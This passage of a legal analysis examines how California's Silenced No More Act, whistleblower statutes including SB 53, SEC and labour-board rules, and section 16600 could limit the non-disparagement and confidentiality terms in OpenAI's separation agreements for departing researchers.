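If a court finds that OpenAI had to include the sentence and left it out, it could hold the whole non-disparagement clause unenforceable or only stop the company from applying it to statements about unlawful acts. The Act would help someone who wants to criticise lawful conduct only if the whole clause is unenforceable.

The statute's wording and history both favour the employee. Subdivision (b)(2) makes "any provision in violation of paragraph (1)" unenforceable, and the requirement to include the sentence is part of paragraph (1). An early version of the bill banned provisions in severance agreements only "to the extent" that they denied the right to disclose unlawful acts. Opponents asked whether an offending provision would be unenforceable entirely or only in part, and the bill's author agreed to remove the phrase from subdivision (b). The legislature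 kept the phrase in subdivision (a), which deals with current employees, so the difference looks deliberate.

Law firms have generally warned employers to expect the stricter result. Fisher Phillips wrote that a provision without the language would be against public policy and unenforceable. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) treats the language as a condition for enforcing a clause that would otherwise hide unlawful acts. The firms' employer clients would prefer a milder reading, but lawyers also have reason to warn clients about the worst case.

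OpenAI could still argue that leaving out the required sentence doesn't make a clause unenforceable against criticism of lawful matters. The official digest of SB 331 links unenforceability to the ban on prohibiting disclosure and mentions the sentence separately, after that. The committee also assured employers that they could still prevent such criticism. Crowell & Moring's *California Implements Greater Restrictions on Employee Settlement, Separation and Other Employment Agreements* says the same, provided the clause includes the sentence. A judge might think it excessive to free someone to criticise a research paper because a contract lacked a notice about harassment. But the committee was analysing a version of the bill that did not yet require the sentence in separation agreements, so its assurance doesn't show what should happen when the sentence is missing. The enacted text is the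 better guide because it covers that case.

Paragraph 18, the severability clause, would probably save the rest of the contract, including the waiver of claims. The Act supports that result because (b)(2) makes the "provision" unenforceable, whereas the equivalent rule for current employees makes "any agreement or document" unenforceable. Paragraph 18 would be less useful for saving the non-disparagement clause. It lets a court remove unlawful words, but a court would have to add a missing sentence to repair that clause.

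The missing sentence could also undermine the promise to keep the contract secret. Including an unlawful provision in a separation agreement is an unlawful employment practice. A former employee with reasonable cause to think OpenAI had done this could argue that the clause was information about an unlawful act, and that the company could not forbid them to reveal it. Subdivision (e) would not defeat this argument, because it lets the company keep only the amount of a severance payment secret.

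Courts have given almost no guidance on this. As of early December 2026, no appellate decision appears to have interpreted subdivision (b), and no court appears to have ruled on a separation agreement that lacks the sentence. A trial judge in Los Angeles has considered the separate rule on signing periods.

### Seven days and five business days

OpenAI allowed seven days for signing, which normally include exactly five business days, the statutory minimum. A public holiday would have left only four. The contract also includes a statement, in the middle of the waiver in paragraph 7, that the employee "has been advised to consult with legal counsel", which probably satisfies the duty to mention a lawyer.

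Giving employees five business days might not be enough, because the Act requires a "reasonable" period and five business days is only the minimum. An employee with millions of dollars at stake, who had to find a lawyer and get advice on two companies' equity documents, could argue that a week was unreasonable. OpenAI's resistance to requests for more time would support that argument. Employees may choose to sign early, but the employer must not induce them to by threatening to withdraw the offer before the reasonable period ends. If a reasonable period was two weeks, a document that expired after one week looks very much like such a threat.

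In *Myles Hamilton v. Unruly Agency Limited Liability Company* (2025), two account managers at an agency for OnlyFans models alleged that the company had trapped them in a conference room until they signed severance agreements. The agency said they had signed in exchange for $5,000, and sued them for breaching the release by bringing a lawsuit. The managers asked Judge Daniel Murphy to dismiss the agency's claim because they had received and signed the agreements on the same day. In a tentative ruling, he refused. He reasoned that the employer must offer five business days but the employee need not use them, and that whether the company had coerced the managers was a question of fact to be decided later.

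The ruling binds no other court, and it leaves open what happens when an employer breaks the timing rule. Subdivision (b)(2) applies only to violations of paragraph (1), and the signing period is in paragraph (4), so an employee would have to rely on the general principle, cited in Murphy, that a contract contrary to an express provision of law is unenforceable. The employee could gain more from this argument than from one about a missing sentence, which affects only particular clauses, because an unlawful signing period affects consent to the whole document, including the waiver of claims. Seyfarth Shaw reads the Act as permitting a general release only if the employer gives the required notice and time.

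### Which statements the Act protects

A researcher who says that a manager harassed them has the clearest protection. The contract's exception already covers sexual harassment, and the Act extends to harassment based on race, religion, disability and other protected characteristics. To show why this broader coverage was needed, the Senate committee cited the case of Ifeoma Ozoma, who said she had experienced racial and other discrimination at Pinterest. She had signed a non-disclosure agreement and feared bankruptcy if she spoke. The researcher also does not have to prove that the behaviour was severe enough to win a harassment case. The committee adopted the reasonable-belief test partly to protect people whose claims might fail on that technical point.

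The statement that the company is breaking a safety law should also qualify, because subdivision (c) includes "any other conduct" that the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. The Act doesn't limit who may hear the information, so the researcher could go to a newspaper as well as to a regulator. However, the phrase "in the workplace" could exclude the statement, because an AI model that endangers the public may cause harm far from the office where the company built it.

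A narrow reading would limit the phrase to the treatment of staff. The Act is part of an anti-discrimination law, and the sentence it prescribes gives harassment and discrimination as examples. In the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Department Releases Guidance Addressing Confidentiality and Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2022), which announced the official guidance, director Kevin Kish referred to letting victims of harassment and discrimination speak out.

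The best evidence for a broader reading is an example from the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee explained that a restaurant could make its employees promise not to criticise burgers that merely tasted bad, but could not stop them from revealing that the burgers contained spoiled meat in violation of health codes. Spoiled meat endangers customers rather than cooks, but the unlawful act occurs at work. By the same reasoning, if a company skips a legally required safety test, the unlawful act occurs at work even if the danger is to the public. The committee's example does not bind a court, but it concerns almost exactly the point in dispute and fits the broad wording of subdivision (c).

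The Act protects information about unlawful conduct, and much reckless research may be legal, so criticizing research as dangerous is not enough to gain protection. In May 2024, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who did not claim to be a lawyer, argued that general criticism of OpenAI for pursuing unsafe research would fall outside section 12964.5 unless the speaker believed that it amounted to criminal endangerment or something similar. The commenter thought that copyright problems would probably qualify and that workplace harassment certainly would. The main point is right, but the commenter wrongly suggested that the conduct must be roughly criminal, when a breach of a civil regulation is also unlawful. The commenter also left out the requirement that the speaker have reasonable cause for the belief.

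The Act does not directly protect a researcher who says that a company's paper is poor work, because that criticism does not disclose unlawful conduct. The same is usually true of saying that the company broke a public safety promise that no law required it to keep. A researcher who reasonably believed that the promise had illegally misled customers or investors could claim protection for revealing the deception, but disappointment at a change of policy would not be enough. Otherwise, the Act helps with these two statements only if omitting the sentence it requires makes the whole non-disparagement clause unenforceable. The text of (b)(2) supports that result, but no court appears to have tested the argument.

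## How whistleblower laws and section 16600 limit confidentiality and other terms

The researcher's fifth statement, about unpublished test results, is the hardest to protect, because it reveals inside information and the researcher knows of no broken law. The duty to keep such facts confidential may restrict researchers more than the non-disparagement clause does. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Beth Barnes listed confidentiality agreements first among the main forces that discourage researchers from criticising AI companies. As far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty for disparagement had never affected her decisions. She cared more about being known for keeping her word, so that companies would trust her with confidential information.

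Whistleblower laws limit confidentiality by protecting certain reports to certain recipients. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contract terms that stop people from practising their profession, and courts have applied it to very broad confidentiality clauses.

### Who may report what, and to whom

Most whistleblower laws stop employers from punishing staff. A former employee is more likely to worry about being sued for breach of contract, so it matters whether a law also limits what a contract may forbid.

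California's general whistleblower law is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. Section 232.5 covers working conditions, and section 1107.1 contains the employee protections of SB 53, the frontier AI law California adopted in September 2025. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, also has a rule against silencing informants.

| Provision | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Limit on contracts |
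|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Conduct they reasonably believe breaks a law or regulation | Government agencies, public inquiries, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Bars a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reports; does not mention contracts |
| Labor Code 232.5 | Employees | Working conditions, but not trade secrets or proprietary information | No stated limit | Bars employers from requiring silence as a condition of employment |
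| Labor Code 1107.1 (SB 53) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a similar colleague with power to investigate | Bars contracts that prevent such reports |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | Possible breaches of securities law | SEC staff | Bars enforcing a confidentiality agreement against such reports |

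Section 1102.5 does not use the word "contract", but this probably matters less than it seems, since California courts can refuse to enforce a contract that defeats a statute's policy. In the Juul case, the federal court accepted that a confidentiality agreement, together with the company's policies and practices, could violate the section. The section's use of the word "employee" is a bigger problem for someone who has already left. But the 2024 General Release preserves the right to file charges with government agencies, so a former OpenAI employee would not have to rely on section 1102.5 alone.

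Section 232.5 is unusual because it does not restrict who may hear the information. In *Doe v. Google* (2020), the California Court of Appeal described it as part of a state policy against employers restricting speech about conditions of employment. It applies more clearly to the confidentiality agreement staff sign when they join than to an exit contract, because signing an exit contract is not a condition of employment. It could help a researcher who describes a safety team's long hours, but it would not cover a model's test results.

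### SB 53 and people who have left

SB 53 lets some employees report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. Under section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code (2025), a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making the reports in the table. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making reports under section 1102.5. A frontier developer is a company that trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, counted OpenAI as a frontier developer in January 2026.

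Section 1107 of the California Labor Code defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) if the theft causes harm. LawAI thought the definition probably covered most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but warned that a court might limit it to part of the safety team. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, in the San Francisco Public Press, quotes an advocate of broader rules who complained that the protection had been "winnowed down" to certain people and certain threats.

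A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its controllers. Test results showing that a model greatly helps human criminals attack computer networks would therefore not qualify as evidence of a catastrophic risk, however large the likely damage.

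These sections do not mention former staff. Someone who left OpenAI in 2024 was never a covered employee, because the definition did not exist until SB 53 took effect in January 2026. They could argue from the word "enforce" that the company may not now use an old contract to block a report, but the law protects a "covered employee" and they no longer have the job that would make them one. People who leave now have a better argument, especially if they receive the exit papers before their last day. The ban on entering into such contracts would achieve little if a company could require silence from departing safety staff.

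SB 53 also changes how the law treats the researcher's second statement, about a broken safety promise. Large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. LawAI explains that failing to follow the framework, or making materially false statements about those risks, now violates California law. Any employee may report these violations under section 1102.5. A promise that was only a public commitment in 2024 could now be a legal duty if the company has included it in its framework.

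### Federal limits

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblower Network News reported in 2024 that the SEC had fined at least one privately held company under the rule, so OpenAI's private status would be no defence. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to federal authorities. The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding. Even a finding against OpenAI would not free people to talk to a newspaper, because the rule covers only communication with the SEC.

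In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks federal labour law by offering a severance agreement whose broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms would make employees give up their right to act together. The ruling generally does not protect supervisors, so it may not cover the many senior researchers who manage other people. The ruling's future is also doubtful. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reported that new appointments in August 2026 had given the board a third Republican member and that it was set to rethink Biden-era decisions. The first precedent the enlarged majority reversed, in September, concerned workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

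### Telling a regulator and telling a journalist

Suppose the researcher tells a regulator that the company is breaking a safety law. Section 1102.5 protects a current employee, and a former employee can rely on the contract's exception for agency charges. Federal trade-secret law also lets people disclose trade secrets to the authorities in confidence to report a suspected violation, so the researcher could include technical evidence.

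If the researcher takes the same story to a journalist, section 1102.5 no longer protects them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI as saying that California law generally protects whistleblowers from dismissal only when they report internally or to the government. Bullock was discussing dismissal, not exit contracts. The Silenced No More Act might still protect the researcher's account of the illegal conduct, though handing over trade secrets as proof would be risky.

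Bullock was commenting on a dispute over what OpenAI's staff may tell outsiders. The company had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three disagreed. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and their joint letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate a security incident, and that talking to METR was his job. When Bullock commented, he did not yet know what they had shared or with whom. He knew of no law protecting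 disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one, but he declined to judge whether the firings were right.

The law is less likely to protect a researcher who discloses the unpublished test results, even if only to a regulator. Section 1102.5 doesn't apply if the researcher has no reason to think anyone has broken the law. SB 53 applies if the researcher is a covered employee and the results point to a catastrophic danger, but the report must go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. A report to California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't qualify, although that office receives companies' own incident reports. The results might still reveal a violation, for example if the company had made false public statements about the risk. Section 1102.5 would then cover a report to any government agency.

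The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of this gap. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or to national security, without requiring them to show a threat to 50 people or a breach of the law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed it by 20 August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discussed it in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

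None of these laws clearly protects a researcher who gives the results to a journalist. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. The researcher would have to challenge the confidentiality term itself, and section 16600 is the best basis for doing so.

### When a confidentiality clause stops people from working

Under section 16600, a contract that restrains anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business is "to that extent void". The exceptions mainly concern people who sell a business or leave a partnership. *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008) established that even narrow non-compete clauses in California employment contracts are invalid. The decision also dealt with releases of "any and all" claims.

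Two companion sections took effect in 2024. Section 16600.1 makes it unlawful to put a void non-compete clause in an employment contract. Section 16600.5 covers any contract that the chapter makes void, wherever and whenever the parties signed it. An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and a former employee who sues and wins can recover legal fees. That could change the balance of risk for OpenAI, whose contract otherwise makes the losing party pay those fees.

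The easiest term to challenge in the 2024 General Release is the promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with employees, suppliers and investors. Jacob Hilton read it as a ban on taking those relationships for oneself. That reading is less alarming for critics, but it makes the promise much like a non-solicitation clause, and a Court of Appeal held such a clause void in *Dowell v. Biosense Webster* (2009). But in an early ruling in the Juul case, the federal court rejected a challenge to a non-solicitation clause because Marcie Hamilton had not adequately alleged that it harmed her trade or business.

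*Brown v. TGS Management* (2020) extended section 16600 to confidentiality terms. Richard Brown worked in statistical arbitrage, a highly specialised kind of securities trading. His contract treated as confidential any information that was "usable in" or "relates to" the securities industry. Even something he knew before joining could become confidential unless he had written records to prove he knew it. The Court of Appeal called these terms a "de facto noncompete provision". Mondaq's *California Court Strikes Down Overbroad Confidentiality Agreement as a De Facto Non-Compete* reproduces the court's explanation that they barred him "in perpetuity from doing any work in the securities field".

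The case also matters because it began in arbitration, where OpenAI's contract sends most disputes. The arbitrator declined to decide whether the confidentiality terms were legal because he could not foresee what Brown would do in his next job. According to Seyfarth's *California Court of Appeal Extends the Reach of Section 16600* (2020), the court reversed the judgment confirming the award. Brown was challenging the terms as written, so the court considered his future job irrelevant and said the arbitrator had to rule on them. Courts rarely correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes, but *Brown* gives a former OpenAI employee some hope of a second hearing on this point.

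Littler, a law firm that represents employers, argued that courts should confine *Brown* to its unusual facts. Littler also cites older decisions, including *Fowler v. Varian* (1987), which held that agreements protecting an employer's proprietary information do not violate section 16600. Those decisions still matter because the clause in *Brown* went far beyond one employer's secrets.

### Google's confidentiality rules

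The most useful comparison for an AI company is a long dispute over Google's rules for its workers. It began in 2016, after Google fired a product manager at Nest, its smart-home business. Google reinstated him two months later, after he had given notice of his claims. He sued as John Doe, along with two other workers, under a California law that lets employees seek penalties on the state's behalf. They alleged that Google's rules prevented them from discussing their work with prospective employers, reporting illegal conduct and writing a novel about Silicon Valley. The trial court dismissed most of the claims, holding that only the federal labour board could hear them, but the Court of Appeal revived them in 2020.

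In January 2022, the San Francisco Superior Court ruled for the workers on section 16600 in *Doe v. Google*. Google's agreement defined confidential information as "any information in any form that relates to Google or Google's business" and that is not generally known, and it barred disclosure to any third party without written permission. The court acknowledged that this definition was narrower than the one in *Brown*, which covered a whole industry, but still found a de facto non-compete. Google objected that the agreement didn't stop people from describing their skills to a new employer. The judge replied that a term can violate section 16600 without an explicit ban.

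The workers were less successful on whistleblowing. Google's agreement expressly allowed employees to give information to government agencies, and the workers could not show that this exception was inadequate on its face. OpenAI could argue the same about its own exceptions.

Google settled for $27 million, and a judge approved the deal in December 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Pays California, Workers Largest PAGA-Only Settlement* (2023), the state labour agency said the case had led Google to change its policies. Albergotti (2023) reported in *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism* that Google admitted no wrongdoing and maintained that its policies were legitimate. Because the parties settled, no appellate court reviewed the 2022 ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

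Like Google's clause, OpenAI's paragraph 12 is broad and requires written consent. An AI researcher could hardly discuss methods with a new employer without mentioning something it covers. A judge who agreed with the Google ruling might well strike the paragraph down, but the researcher would still face the separate confidentiality agreement signed on joining. Trade-secret law also applies without any contract, and it could cover detailed test results that OpenAI had kept secret for commercial reasons. Section 16600 therefore gives the researcher a reasonable defence to a contract claim, but leaking the results would still be risky.

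### When the next job involves criticism

Section 16600 might also limit the non-disparagement clause for people whose jobs now involve assessing AI companies. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former staff who may have signed the clause and had moved to government AI safety institutes and independent evaluators. One commenter there argued that the clause would be "open to more avenues of legal attack" if OpenAI enforced it against someone whose new job required disparagement, because that person could call it a restriction on engaging in business. Another worried that an evaluation might count as disparagement if it was unusually critical of OpenAI compared with its competitors.

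Under the reasoning in *Brown*, a clause can restrain someone from practising a profession without mentioning competition, which gives this argument some support. An evaluator who is allowed to publish only favourable findings about one of the largest developers cannot do the job properly, and few clients would trust the results.

Hilton, in the same discussion, doubted that most of these people's jobs involved disparagement. He said that someone in AI policy or evaluation usually has good reason not to attack companies in public, because it could make them seem partisan. OpenAI could add that Brown's contract barred him from an entire field, while an evaluator bound by paragraph 14 can still test models and report measured results. The paragraph covers only statements made in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm", which a careful technical report normally is not. Most other signatories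 could work as engineers or researchers for decades without needing to criticise OpenAI.

The argument is therefore plausible for a small group and weak for everyone else. *Brown* and the Google ruling both concerned confidentiality, so a court would have to extend them to a ban on criticism. The words "to that extent void" would also limit the benefit, because they void the clause only where it restrains someone's work. An evaluator might win the right to publish a damning assessment of an OpenAI model as part of the job, but still be bound by the clause when posting about the company's executives outside work.
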